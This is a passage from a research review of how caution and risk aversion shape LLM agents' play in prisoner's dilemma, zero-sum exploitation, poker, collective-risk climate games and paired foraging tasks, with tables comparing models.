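| GPT-5.4 Nano | 44% | 68% |
| Grok 4.20 | 27% | 91% |

Risk aversion could in principle explain a change in cooperation, because multiplying payoffs by five has the same effect as multiplying *a* by five. In the ten-round example, that would raise the share of reciprocating partners an agent needs to justify cooperating from 16 to 83 per cent, so higher stakes should produce more defection. Grok and GPT-5.4 Nano instead cooperated least when the penalties were tiny. Qwen became slightly less cooperative as stakes rose, but mostly between a tenth of the baseline and the baseline. The changes look more like a response to unusual numbers than consistent risk aversion.

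At the two smallest penalty scales, all five models cooperated more with the persona "You are selfish" than with "You are cooperative". At larger scales, Claude and Gemini cooperated more with the "cooperative" persona, but Qwen and Grok never did. The prompt presented the game as a criminal interrogation, so a model might have taken "cooperative" to mean helpful to the police, though that wouldn't explain why the effect depends on the size of the penalties. *Towards Predictive Models of Strategic Behaviour in Large Language Model Agents* (Za, Panos and Čuhel) similarly found that different model families responded in opposite ways to the same instruction to be rational.

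Identifying a model's strategy from a short game is also hard. Tit-for-tat, grim trigger and unconditional cooperation produce identical moves if neither player defects. Han and colleagues assigned each game to whichever of four simple strategies it most resembled, but about 95 per cent of the games labelled tit-for-tat did not fit any of the four exactly. To find an agent's loss limit, an experimenter has to pair the agent with a partner that defects.

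Leon and colleagues come closest to testing a cautious persona in this game. Their agents played Split or Steal, a prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs used here, where splitting means cooperating and stealing means defecting. Four small open models, assigned 20 personas, played 15 rounds in Portuguese against GPT-4.1 mini, with a short conversation before each choice. Both players split in about 74 per cent of rounds, and one stole while the other split in fewer than 11 per cent.

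One persona was Carla, a nurse and mother of two who prefers something certain to risking everything. Leon and colleagues put her in a "principled" group, whose members cooperated consistently and rarely exploited their partners or were exploited by them. André, a student who loves risk, was in the two-person "analytical" group, which exploited its partners the most.

This fits the idea that caution supports conditional cooperation. With a partner that usually splits, a steady 3 points per round may look safer than stealing 5 and provoking retaliation. But Carla's group also included a woman who always keeps her word and another who always wants to win, and André's included an emotionally detached persona. Each persona played only eight games, and Carla's description also mentions protecting her family. A better test would give the same persona different levels of risk aversion and pair it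 with partners that defect at different rates. If caution favours reciprocity, the cautious version should cooperate at first and stop soon after its partner defects, instead of defecting from round one.

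## Using an opponent's mistakes without giving up a guaranteed payoff

In a zero-sum game, one player wins exactly what the other loses, so the players cannot both gain by cooperating, as they can in the stag hunt and the prisoner's dilemma. A cautious agent can still guarantee itself a certain average payoff, but it may then earn little from an opponent that plays badly. It could earn more by guessing what the opponent will do and taking advantage of it, at the risk of guessing wrong.

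### Exploitability

In matching pennies, each player secretly chooses heads or tails. The agent wins a point if the choices match and loses a point if they don't. If it always shows heads, an opponent can show tails and win every round. If it tosses the coin, it averages 0 whatever the opponent does. Tossing the coin is its equilibrium strategy, and 0 is its security level. In any two-player zero-sum game, an equilibrium strategy guarantees the security level on average, an amount also called the value of the game.

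Choosing by coin toss also averages 0 points per round against an opponent that shows heads 70 per cent of the time, although always showing heads would earn 0.4. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Opponent-Exploitation Subgame Refinement*, call equilibrium play overly conservative against weak opponents for this reason. But an agent that always shows heads loses a point per round if the opponent switches to tails.

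Exploitability measures that danger. Jeary and Turrini (2023), in *Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies*, define it as

exploitability = value of the game − worst-case average payoff.

Tossing the coin has an exploitability of 0 and always showing heads has an exploitability of 1. Showing heads 60 per cent of the time has an exploitability of 0.2 and earns 0.08 points per round against the opponent that favours heads.

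In a single round, an agent can't reduce the risk without also reducing the gain. Suppose an agent playing matching pennies guesses that the opponent will show heads, follows this guess with probability λ and otherwise tosses the coin. If the guess is right, it earns 1 − λ less than the best possible reply would. If the opponent shows tails, it earns 1 + λ less. *Safe Exploitative Play with Untrusted Type Beliefs* (2024) proves that no strategy for this game improves on this trade-off.

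### Staking only what the opponent has given away

In a repeated game, the agent can risk what it has already gained. In *Safe Opponent Exploitation*, Ganzfried and Sandholm (2015) showed how to do this without ever risking the value of the game. According to Jeary and Turrini, Ganzfried and Sandholm had earlier conjectured that this was impossible. The method depends on gifts, which are actions that lose the opponent points even when the agent is only playing its equilibrium strategy.

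Matching pennies has no gifts, so suppose the opponent can also pass, which gives the agent half a point. The table shows the agent's payoffs, and the opponent's are the negatives of these.

| | Opponent shows heads | Opponent shows tails | Opponent passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent shows heads** | 1 | −1 | 0.5 |
| **Agent shows tails** | −1 | 1 | 0.5 |

The value of the game is still 0, because a sensible opponent never passes. The agent keeps an account of gifts, which starts at zero, and repeats four steps:

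1. It works out the best response to its current guess about the opponent, and how exploitable that response is.
2. If the account holds at least that much, the agent plays the best response. Otherwise it plays its equilibrium strategy.
3. Once it sees the opponent's action, it works out what its own strategy earns on average against that action, subtracts the value of the game and adds the result to the account.
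4. It updates its guess about the opponent.

Suppose the agent guesses that the opponent favours heads. Always showing heads has an exploitability of 1, so the agent needs a full point in the account before it can do so.

| Round | Account before | Agent's strategy | Opponent's action | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | Toss the coin | Heads | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | Toss the coin | Pass | +0.5 |
| 3 | 0.5 | Toss the coin | Heads | 0 |
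| 4 | 0.5 | Toss the coin | Pass | +0.5 |
| 5 | 1 | Always heads | Heads | +1 |
| 6 | 2 | Always heads | Tails | −1 |
| 7 | 1 | Always heads | Tails | −1 |
| 8 | 0 | Toss the coin | | |

The opponent catches on in round six, but the agent stops exploiting it before the account goes below zero. By then the agent has lost everything it gained, including the point it would have kept by tossing the coin in every round. The method guarantees the value of the game, which is 0 here, but not what equilibrium play would have earned against this opponent.

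The agent must count average payoffs instead of actual winnings when deciding how much to risk, because winnings can come from luck. Suppose it tosses a coin to choose its side in round one of ordinary matching pennies and, if it wins, risks the point by showing heads in round two. An opponent that expects this shows tails and wins the point back. If the agent loses round one, it tosses the coin again and averages 0 in round two. Its average total over the two rounds is therefore minus half a point, which is below the guaranteed 0.

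An agent that waits to save a full point from gifts before playing its best response may run out of rounds. If the opponent shows heads 60 per cent of the time, tails 20 per cent and passes 20 per cent, the best response is to always show heads, which earns an average of 0.5 points per round, compared with 0.1 for tossing the coin. But in 44 per cent of ten-round games, the opponent passes at most once in the first nine rounds, so the agent never gets to use this response. It could start earlier by risking less than a full point. With half a point in the account, it can show heads 75 per cent of the time, which risks exactly that amount and earns 0.3 points on average.

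Safe exploitation is impossible when the opponent makes no gifts. In ordinary matching pennies and in rock-paper-scissors, every action does equally well against the equilibrium strategy, so even a predictable opponent gives the agent no surplus to risk. An agent can easily beat an opponent that shows heads 70 per cent of the time in matching pennies, but only by taking some risk.

The method also requires an exact equilibrium, which nobody can compute for a game as large as two-player no-limit Texas Hold'em, with about 10¹⁶¹ decision points. Jeary and Turrini replace the value of the game with the worst-case payoff of whatever strategy the agent starts with. This is practical, but it guarantees less. If the starting strategy could lose a tenth of a chip per hand to a perfect opponent, so could the agent. In games with hidden cards, their version also assumes that the opponent would have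 played perfectly with any cards it didn't hold, so that the agent doesn't overestimate its gains from the opponent's mistakes.

### Accepting a small loss

An agent willing to risk a small fixed amount doesn't need gifts. *Best of Both Worlds* (Müller, Schneider and colleagues, February 2025) presents a method that works even in rock-paper-scissors. The agent mostly plays its equilibrium strategy, but with a small probability it follows a learning algorithm that looks for a better strategy. When a different strategy would have done much better than equilibrium in past play, the agent doubles this probability and restarts the learning algorithm.

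The doubling keeps the total loss small. While the probability is at its lowest, the agent can lose at most 1 unit on average compared with equilibrium play, where a unit is the difference between winning and losing one round. It doubles the probability only after it has gained at least 1 unit. It then risks 2 units, and gains at least 2 before it risks 4. If the opponent suddenly improves, the earlier gains cover all but 1 unit of the loss. Against an opponent with a fixed weakness, the winnings grow in proportion to the number of rounds.

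Exploiting an opponent's mistakes in this way takes a very long game. With the settings Müller and colleagues give, an agent in a ten-round game of rock-paper-scissors would play its equilibrium strategy 93 per cent of the time throughout. In a million-round game against an opponent that always plays rock, the agent would need about 230,000 rounds to switch entirely to the learned strategy. Most experiments with language models last between ten and a hundred rounds.

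Li and Huang (July 2026), in *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits*, instead limit how much the agent can lose on average in each hand. Their method treats an opponent's habit as real only when the evidence puts it more than 10 percentage points away from equilibrium play. It then looks for a response that does well if the opponent sometimes follows the habit and otherwise plays freely. Before using the response, the program calculates its largest possible average loss against any opponent and rejects the response if that loss exceeds the limit. A wrong guess about the opponent can therefore reduce the agent's winnings, but it can't push the possible average loss over the limit.

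The main tests used Leduc Hold'em, a two-player poker game with six cards. Against one opponent with many small weaknesses, a half-cautious response captured 46 per cent of the best response's gain with only 6 per cent of its exploitability. Across 24 scripted opponents, the method gained 6.2 times as much as a rule that waits for firm evidence and then exploits fully. Switching at random between equilibrium and a best response was far more exploitable, at 2.04 chips per hand compared with 0.15. In an audit of 36,000 hands across three games, no strategy exceeded its limit.

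These guarantees allow different total losses. A limit of 0.15 chips per hand allows an average loss of 120 chips over the 800 hands in one of Li and Huang's test matches, whereas the account of gifts allows none. The calculation is exact only in games small enough for a program to search completely.

### Cautious and bold models at the poker table

*Behavioural Signatures of Risk-Sensitive Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, published in July 2026, measured how cautiously six models play no-limit Texas Hold'em without being told to be careful. Each table had six players, who started with 1,000 chips each. Before the cards were dealt, two players made forced bets, called blinds, of 5 and 10 chips. The researchers recorded how often each model chose to put chips in before the first shared cards appeared, and how often it raised.

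Each model first played 30 sessions of 100 hands against copies of itself. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Qwen3.6-Plus and DeepSeek-V4-Pro entered about 18 to 23 per cent of hands, while GPT-5.4 entered about 45 per cent. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5-Pro fell in between. The differences between models were larger than the variation between a model's own sessions. In another 30 sessions with all six models at one table, four played much as before, while GPT-5.4 became bolder and Gemini more cautious.

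The bold model won the most hands at the mixed table. The last column is the share of hands won times the average win, a rough figure for winnings before subtracting losses.

| Model | Hands won | Average chips won in those hands | Chips won per hand played |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 30.8% | 130 | 40 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 19.2% | 168 | 32 |
| MiMo-V2.5-Pro | 18.7% | 147 | 27 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 12.9% | 125 | 16 |
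| Qwen3.6-Plus | 12.1% | 100 | 12 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 8.1% | 163 | 13 |

This doesn't show that boldness was profitable, because the paper doesn't report how much each model lost in the hands it didn't win. A player that enters almost half of all hands can win more of them than anyone else and still lose chips overall. The complete game logs are public, so anyone could calculate the profits.

When the researchers raised the big blind in steps from 10 chips to 200, most models became more cautious. The share of hands Claude entered fell by nearly 5 percentage points with each step. GPT-5.4 mainly cut back on raising, and Gemini barely changed. Playing fewer hands isn't obviously safer here, because a player that always folds still loses chips to the blinds. It loses about 2.5 chips per hand at the lowest stakes and 50, or 5 per cent of its starting chips, at the highest.

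Most models also became more cautious when one player had only 500 or 100 chips. An agent trying to reach a target by a deadline would often gamble more in that position, but the prompt set no target.

The study provides little evidence about whether models can exploit one another. The prompt described only the current hand, so a model could not learn that a particular opponent folded too often. With six players, even an exact equilibrium strategy doesn't guarantee that a player breaks even.

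### Can an opponent exploit caution?

A cautious style can be exploited, but probably less than a reckless one. *StratFormer* (Caen, Winands and Soemers, 2026) built scripted Leduc Hold'em opponents by adding biases to equilibrium play. With equally strong biases, exploitability was 0.48 big blinds per hand for a player that folded too much, 0.33 for one that never raised, and 1.26 for one biased towards raising.

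Caen and colleagues then trained a neural network to recognise and exploit these habits. Compared with equilibrium play on the same cards, it gained 0.084 big blinds per hand against the strongly biased folder and 0.821 against the strongly biased raiser. It did slightly worse than equilibrium play against milder versions of the folder and the player that never raised. It also lost an extra 0.05 big blinds per hand against an equilibrium opponent, because its training encouraged safety but didn't guarantee it.

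In *SAGE*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested a language model against a cautious opponent in Liar's Dice. In their version, each player starts with two three-sided dice and can see only their own. Players take turns claiming how many dice on the table show a given face, with ones counting as any face. After the first claim, each player must either make a higher claim or challenge the last one. If the challenged claim is false, the player who made it loses a die; otherwise the challenger does.

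The cautious opponent was also a language model, whose "Conservative Challenger" prompt described it as patient, reluctant to escalate and slow to accuse. SAGE, the system playing against it, gives a model the equilibrium strategy for its position, an estimate of the opponent's style and hypotheses about what it may have overlooked in similar past games. In one game, SAGE estimated a 92.5 per cent chance that the opponent was conservative. It therefore claimed two threes instead of three, predicting that the opponent would raise the claim rather than challenge it. The opponent raised to a false claim, and SAGE challenged it and won.

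The equilibrium strategy would have made the same claim 29 per cent of the time, so the example is less impressive than it sounds. The experiment in which opponents changed style is more informative. In two of the games, Liar's Dice and Goofspiel, the opponent became conservative halfway through a match, and the scores below are for the second half. The Liar's Dice opponent was a bluffer in the first half. In Goofspiel, players bid numbered cards for prizes. The opponent first bid its highest cards on the biggest prizes, and was then prompted never to bid more than a prize was worth.

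| Player | Liar's Dice | Goofspiel |
|---|---|---|
| SAGE | +24 | +236 |
| Equilibrium strategy | +24 | +92 |
| Language model without help | −4 | +139 |

In Liar's Dice, the conservative opponent lost heavily to SAGE, and just as heavily to an equilibrium strategy that didn't try to predict its play. Its losses therefore came from outright mistakes caused by its caution. SAGE gained nothing extra from modelling the opponent, perhaps because it mistook the opponent for a random player, as it consistently did with conservative players in the study's other Liar's Dice matches. The unaided model couldn't exploit the mistakes at all.

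In Goofspiel, an opponent can exploit a cautious agent whose caution is easy to recognise. In one game, SAGE predicted that a conservative opponent would bid 1 for a prize worth 2. It bid 2, won the prize and saved its 4 for later, whereas the equilibrium strategy usually bid the 4. SAGE also did well against an opponent that always bid the prize's exact value, so the weakness was probably predictability more than caution. A cautious agent could protect itself by varying its bids.

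SAGE has no limit on its losses, and it can lose a lot by departing from equilibrium. In Leduc Hold'em, it lost almost 3 chips per game to the same language model given only the equilibrium strategy.

### Why the guarantee fails when both players can gain

In a two-player zero-sum game, the opponent's best reply is also the one that hurts the agent most, so an agent that prepares for the worst case is preparing for a competent opponent. *why you should minimax in two player zero sum games*, a post on the Alignment Forum, uses this fact to argue for playing safe. Against a rational opponent, the agent can't expect more than the value of the game, so it loses nothing by settling for that. The post notes that the argument doesn't hold in games that have more than two players or aren't zero-sum.

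In the stag hunt, a partner can hurt an agent that hunts stag only by hunting hare, which earns the partner 2 instead of the 3 it would get from a shared stag. A competent partner that expects the agent to hunt stag has no reason to hunt hare. But an agent that insists on its security level, the payoff of 2 it can guarantee itself, must always hunt hare.

The account of gifts doesn't help in the stag hunt. Hunting hare earns exactly 2 whatever the partner does, so the account stays at zero and the agent can never risk hunting stag. Over ten rounds with a partner that always hunts stag, the agent earns 20 points instead of the 30 it would earn by hunting stag too.

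In the prisoner's dilemma, the account can grow only if the agent first exploits its partner. When two agents follow this rule, neither ever receives a gift, so both defect in every round, like two players using suspicious tit-for-tat.

An agent in these games must therefore be allowed to risk earning less than its security level. For games that aren't zero-sum, Damer and Gini propose letting the designer set how far below that level the agent's guaranteed payoff may fall. In the stag hunt, an allowance of 0.2 points per round lets the agent hunt stag 10 per cent of the time. With a partner that always hunts stag, it would then earn 2.1 points per round, barely more than by hunting hare. It would earn far more with this partner by using the whole game's allowance on one early trial of stag, as under the loss limit described earlier.

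## Games in which all players share one loss

In the stag hunt, an agent that distrusts its partner can hunt hare and lose nothing. Other games have no such safe action, because the same disaster hits everyone if the group does too little to prevent it. An agent that refuses to cooperate is still exposed to the disaster, so the cautious choice may be to help prevent it.

### A target of 120

*The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change* (Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues, 2008) introduced the best-known game of this kind. Six players start with 40 units each. In each of ten rounds, every player privately pays 0, 2 or 4 units into a common fund, and then everyone sees what each player paid. If the fund reaches 120 by the end, which takes an average of 2 units per player per round, all players keep what they have left. If it falls short, a disaster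 wipes out everyone's savings with probability *p*.

If all six players pay 20 units, each keeps 20. If nobody pays, each keeps 40 with probability 1 − *p*, or 40(1 − *p*) on average. Reaching the target is therefore better for the group when 20 > 40(1 − *p*), or *p* > 1/2. Any total other than 0 or 120 wastes money, because less than 120 doesn't prevent the disaster and anything above 120 adds no protection.

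It is an equilibrium for all six players to contribute nothing whenever *p* is below 1. If the other five pay nothing, one player can raise the fund to 40 at most, so a player that pays *x* keeps (1 − *p*)(40 − *x*) on average, which is highest when *x* is zero. A fund of exactly 120 is also an equilibrium if no player pays more than 40*p*, since a player that paid more would do better by paying nothing and accepting the risk. Six players can reach 120 within that limit only if *p* is at least one-half.

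Most of the original human groups missed the target, and even at a 90 per cent risk only about half reached it, according to *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation*. *Evolutionary Dynamics of Strategic Behavior in a Collective-Risk Dilemma* (Abou Chakra and Traulsen, 2012) adds that most groups missed by a small margin. A narrow miss can leave players with less, on average, than if nobody had paid. At a 90 per cent risk, for example, a player who has paid 20 into a fund that stops at 118 would keep an average of 2 units, rather than 4.

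### Which choice is the safe one

Suppose a player either pays 2 in every round or never pays, and the group fails without its payments. Let *q* be the chance that the other five pay their full shares. A player that pays keeps 20 for certain if they do, and keeps 20 with probability 1 − *p* if they don't. A player that never pays keeps 40 with probability 1 − *p*. A risk-neutral player should pay when

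*q* ≥ (1 − *p*)/*p*.

This threshold is 11 per cent when the risk of disaster is 90 per cent, and 43 per cent when the risk is 70 per cent. When the risk is 50 per cent, the player has to be certain of the others. For a player with constant absolute risk aversion *a* per unit, the condition becomes

*q* ≥ exp(−20*a*) × (1 − *p*)/*p*.

The extra factor is below 1, so risk aversion lowers the threshold. With *a* = 0.05 and a 70 per cent risk, a 16 per cent chance that the others will pay is enough to justify paying. Risk aversion had the opposite effect in the stag hunt, where hunting hare removed all risk. Here, a player that never pays risks losing its savings in the disaster.

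A maximin agent has no such reason to pay. One player can't reach the target of 120 alone, so any action could leave the agent with nothing, and an agent that compares the worst actual payoffs is indifferent between its actions. If it compares worst-case average payoffs instead, it assumes that nobody else will pay and keeps its money. An agent told to avoid risk might therefore pay to make the disaster less likely, or keep its money in case the other players don't pay.

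Caution can also lower payments if the players face other dangers. *Cooperative climate action under background risk* (Luo, de Boer and colleagues, 2025) describes a prediction from economic theory that pandemics or economic crises make people more cautious and may reduce what they pay to protect the climate. A player might want to keep savings for those other dangers. Under constant absolute risk aversion, an independent gain or loss added to the player's savings would not change how much the player pays.

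### Five models at eleven levels of risk

In *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (October 2026), Huynh, Pham and colleagues reported 3,950 games played by five models. They began with groups of six copies of one model, which played ten games at each of 11 risk levels, from no risk to certain disaster. The prompt listed every player's past payments but not the running total. It called the fund a "climate account", stated that the group "must" reach the target and mentioned the equal split twice, but did not specify what the player should aim for.

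The table gives the average payment per player at four of the eleven risk levels. The last two columns cover all eleven, and the final column compares the players' average payoff with the best the group could have achieved.

| Model | No risk | 10% | 50% | 90% | Games reaching 120 | Payoff lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best for the group | 0 | 0 | 0 or 20 | 20 | n/a | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 20.6 | 21.1 | 21.2 | 98% | 26% |
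| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 20.0 | 20.0 | 20.0 | 100% | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.0 | 20.0 | 19.9 | 19.8 | 70% | 25% |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.0 | 18.4 | 18.6 | 18.4 | 2% | 57% |
| Grok 4.20 | 37.4 | 31.9 | 33.6 | 38.2 | 100% | 80% |

Every model except Grok paid about the fair share of 20 at every risk level above zero. People responded to the level of risk much more than the models did. In the original experiment, half the groups reached the target when the risk was 90 per cent, and none did when it was 10 per cent.

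Strong risk aversion could explain why the models paid at low risk. When the risk is 10 per cent, a player that never pays averages 36 units and one that pays its share keeps 20. A player whose risk aversion *a* is 0.11 or more would still prefer the sure 20. That is very cautious, since a player with an *a* of 0.11 would value a coin flip for 40 units at only about 6. Huynh and colleagues reach a similar conclusion with a utility function under which caution falls as savings grow. In the most cautious versions of that function, a player would pay to avoid even the smallest risk of losing everything.

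Four of the five models paid even when there was no risk. Risk aversion can't explain this, because a player at zero risk keeps 40 for certain if it pays nothing and 20 for certain if it pays its share. Concern for the other players can't explain it either, because the payments help nobody. These four models' steady payments at higher risks are therefore poor evidence of caution. The fifth model, Luna, paid nothing at zero risk and the fair share at 10 per cent, as a very cautious player would.

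The models that paid at low risk could often identify that paying lowered their average payoff. In separate calls, Huynh and colleagues asked whether paying 2 every round and reaching the target had a higher average payoff than never paying and missing it. Claude always answered correctly, Gemini did 99 per cent of the time and Luna 84 per cent. Their answers changed with the risk, but the players who answered paid almost the same amount, averaging 20.1 units at 10 per cent risk and 20.3 at 90 per cent. This doesn't rule out risk aversion, since a very cautious agent could still pay despite recognising that paying lowers its average payoff.

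### Stating the goal

The models may have paid at zero risk because they treated the prompt as an instruction to reach the target. Huynh and colleagues first replaced the loaded words, calling the "climate account" a shared account and the target a threshold. Four of the five models still paid roughly the fair share or more at zero risk. The researchers then kept the neutral wording and told the players that "the only thing that matters to you is your own final cash payoff".

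| Average payment with the goal stated | No risk | 10% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.3 | 19.8 | 20.2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 1.4 | 20.2 | 20.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.2 | 7.7 | 20.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 4.8 | 6.4 | 10.1 |
| Grok 4.20 | 36.7 | 36.7 | 38.7 |

With the goal stated, Claude and Gemini behaved like very risk-averse players, paying almost nothing at zero risk and the fair share at 10 per cent. Luna came closest to the risk-neutral pattern, but it wasted the 7.7 units it paid at 10 per cent because none of those games reached the target. Qwen did worst in one respect, paying at all three risk levels without ever reaching the target. Huynh and colleagues tried only one wording of the goal, and only with copies of the same model. Still, anyone measuring a model's caution should state the goal first, because otherwise the model's payments may reflect its guess about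 what the experimenter wants.

### Partners that follow a script

In another 1,000 games, one model played with five programs that all followed the same fixed rule. When the programs never paid, the model could not reach the target alone. When they always paid 4, the fund reached 120 within six rounds without the model's help. In both cases the model did best by paying nothing, but the models paid something in every one of the 500 games with these two rules.

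This standard is too strict, because the agent didn't know that its partners were programs. It might pay in the early rounds to encourage them or to see how they respond. Those reasons no longer apply once nobody can change the outcome. When the programs never pay, the outcome is usually settled after round six, because the fund then holds less than 24 units and six players can add at most 96 in the remaining four rounds. The table shows the average payments before and after that point.

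| Model | Before, if partners never pay | Before, if partners always pay 4 | After, if partners never pay | After, if partners always pay 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 7.7 | 14.2 | 0.1 | 1.1 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 13.6 | 10.9 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 8.5 | 4.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3-235B | 17.8 | 12.3 | 12.1 | 8.1 |
| Grok 4.20 | 19.6 | 16.7 | 11.1 | 16.2 |

Neither caution nor hope can justify the payments Qwen and Grok made after that point. The prompt didn't show the fund's total, so they may have failed to add it up, but the other three models had the same record and mostly stopped paying. Qwen also paid far more when its partners never paid (29.9 units) than when they always paid 2 (18.1).

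Every model except Grok responded to its partners but hardly at all to the level of risk. Across the three fixed amounts that partners paid, the type of partner explained between 69 and 92 per cent of the variation in these models' payments. The level of risk explained at most 5 per cent, even counting its interaction with the type of partner, but would have explained half for a player that always chose the best reply.

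### One missed payment

In groups of six, Qwen agents each paid 2 units per round for nine rounds, and then 95 per cent of them paid nothing in the tenth. Only 2 of 110 games reached the target, but all 110 would have if every agent had paid the same in the tenth round as in the ninth.

Qwen did the same when it played with five programs that always paid 2, leaving the fund exactly 2 units short in 47 of 50 games. In those games, a last payment from Qwen would have met the target. When the risk of loss was 90 per cent, paying would have guaranteed it 20 units, compared with an average of 2.2 for skipping the payment. Even at 10 per cent, paying was slightly better, with a guaranteed 20 units against an average of 19.8, although the group would have done better if nobody had paid at all.

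A single Qwen agent could therefore ruin a group in which every other player paid exactly their share. Huynh and colleagues tested groups of six that combined two models, at risks of 10, 50 and 90 per cent.

| Model | Six copies reach 120 | Five copies and one Qwen | One copy and five Qwens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100% | 100% | 23% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 100% | 37% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 78% | 30% | 3% |
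| Grok 4.20 | 100% | 100% | 83% |

Groups of six Gemini agents almost always pay exactly 120 in total, so they have no surplus to cover a player who skips a round. Claude agents pay about 1 unit more than their share on average, which was enough to cover Qwen's missing payment in all 30 games. Grok's groups were equally safe but paid much more. In games among Grok copies, the fund reached 120 in about round seven, and each player then paid another 13 units that the group didn't need.

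When the researchers deleted the two mentions of an equal split from the prompt, Qwen reached the target in all 30 games. But it paid 34.8 units on average, and its average payoff fell from 10.8 to 5.2, so the success rate alone would be misleading.

### What happens when agents copy the highest earner

Players who contribute less have a higher average payoff than players in the same group who contribute more, whether or not the group succeeds, because all of them face the same disaster. An operator who compares agents within a group and keeps those with the highest payoffs will therefore tend to select the ones that contribute least.

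Huynh and colleagues used the results of the real games to simulate a population in which agents copy others with higher payoffs. When the whole population was a single group of six, Qwen ended up with the largest share at all three levels of risk. At 90 per cent risk, the models this process favoured reached the target in 47 per cent of games, compared with 76 per cent for a model picked at random.

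In a population of 30 that played in random groups of six, Gemini took over almost completely at risks of 50 and 90 per cent. At 90 per cent, a lone Qwen agent earned slightly more than the five Gemini agents in its group, 9.5 units against 9.2. But Gemini agents in groups without Qwen earned 20, and in a larger population this difference affects which agents get copied. At a 10 per cent risk, where reaching the target isn't worth the cost, Qwen won in both populations.

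The winner also depended on which models took part. Without Qwen, Luna won in the population of six. Huynh and colleagues report that, in a different collective-risk game, *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) found that copying successful strategies led larger groups to selfish play and low payoffs. That result concerns the size of the group that shares the loss, whereas Gemini's success came from enlarging the population while keeping groups at six.

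### Two foragers and one location

Players can also jointly choose how much of a shared danger to face. Okada and colleagues (November 2026) had agents from their foraging task play 120 rounds alone and then 60 rounds in pairs. In each paired round, both agents predicted the other's choice and then chose one of the nine steps. Both received the outcome at the midpoint of their choices, rounded up, so choices of 3 and 6 sent the pair to step 5. Each step's reward and 10-point loss were the same for each agent as in solo play.

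Agents with the bold, neutral and "averse" texts formed four kinds of pair, with 100 pairs of each kind. The "averse" agents played cautiously, although the goal in their text was the highest average payoff.

When paired, cautious and bold agents moved towards each other, but the cautious agents moved further. Compared with their solo play, cautious agents advanced by about 0.67 of a step on average, while bold agents retreated by 0.36. Among people doing the same task, the bold players moved further, retreating by 0.54 while the cautious players advanced by 0.34. Moving forward usually brought a high reward in this task, so some of the cautious agents' movement may have been a response to reward rather than a concession to the partner.

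*Blame and Compromise During Risky Dyadic Foraging* also reports that how much people compromised depended on whether their partner did. Okada and colleagues found no detectable reciprocity between agents, and agents closed only about 8 per cent of the gap with their partner from one round to the next, compared with 37 per cent for people. A cautious agent that compromises in such a pair can't expect its partner to do the same.

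After an attack, people who had chosen the safer location accepted 30 per cent of the blame on average, while agents in that position accepted 43 per cent. Ketika Garg, who worked on both studies, says in Caltech's *coming to a consensus during risky decision making* that conflict in a team may depend less on people's differences than on how they assign responsibility. Among the agents, blame was almost unrelated to compromise once the distance between partners was controlled for.

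Pairs with a bold member earned more than pairs without one. The first three columns below come from the experiment. The last two show what the results would have been under other rules if the agents had made the same choices. Under one rule, an attack takes away 40 points. Under the other, the first attack ends the game and the agent keeps what it has earned.

| Pair | Average step | Rounds with an attack | Points per round | Points per round if an attack costs 40 | Total points if the first attack ends the game |
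|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bold and bold | 7.1 | 56% | 15.7 | −1.1 | 38 |
| Bold and neutral | 6.0 | 44% | 15.8 | 2.7 | 46 |
| Bold and averse | 5.9 | 42% | 15.9 | 3.4 | 48 |
| Averse and neutral | 4.3 | 26% | 11.5 | 3.8 | 55 |

The bold pairs did well because the reward grows with the square of the step number, while the loss from an attack stays at 10 points. A success at step 7 earns 49 points, almost five times that loss. The most cautious pair would have earned the most per round if each attack had taken away more than about 37 points, or if the first attack had ended the game. However, the agents might have chosen differently under either rule.

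Even with the original payoffs, replacing the averse agent in a mixed pair with a second bold one left the reward practically unchanged, although it raised the attack rate from 42 to 56 per cent.

### Leaving a margin

A cautious agent can't remove a shared risk alone, but it may be able to make up for another player's mistake. Suppose it has paid 20 units and fears that the fund will end up 2 units short. Paying 2 more leaves it with 18 instead of 20. If a shortfall carries a 90 per cent risk of disaster, a risk-neutral player should pay the extra 2 when the chance of that shortfall is at least 11 per cent. For a risk-averse player with *a* = 0.1, a 4 per cent chance is enough. The mixed groups of five Gemini agents and one Qwen failed 63 per cent of the time, so one Gemini agent should have paid the extra 2 units.

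A group that is ahead of pace can still miss its target if every player relies on the lead. When groups of Luna agents were exactly on pace before the last round, with 108 units in the fund, they reached the target in 92 per cent of games. When they were ahead, with 110 to 118 units, they reached it in only 27 per cent. Luna almost never skipped a payment that was clearly essential, but it skipped 53 per cent of the time when the other five players' usual payments would have been enough. With 110 units in the fund, five of the six players still have to pay. If each skips independently 53 per cent of the time, at least five will pay in only 8 per cent of games.

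Agents should either agree on who may skip a payment or keep paying until the fund reaches the target. Giving each agent a slightly higher target could fail if the agents can see the surplus growing and take it as a reason to stop paying.

Margins are harder to choose when nobody knows exactly where the danger starts. *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* reports experiments in which groups almost always avoided a known threshold, but cooperation collapsed when its location was uncertain. Suppose the target is equally likely to be anywhere between 96 and 144 units, and a miss brings a 90 per cent risk of disaster. If all six players pay 24, they are safe and keep 16 each. A player who pays 2 less adds less than 4 percentage points to the risk and keeps 18 if disaster is avoided, for an average of 17.3. Every player has this same incentive to pay less. But a player with *a* of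 about 0.12 or more would rather pay in full, so strong enough caution can sustain this kind of agreement.

### Insisting and withdrawing

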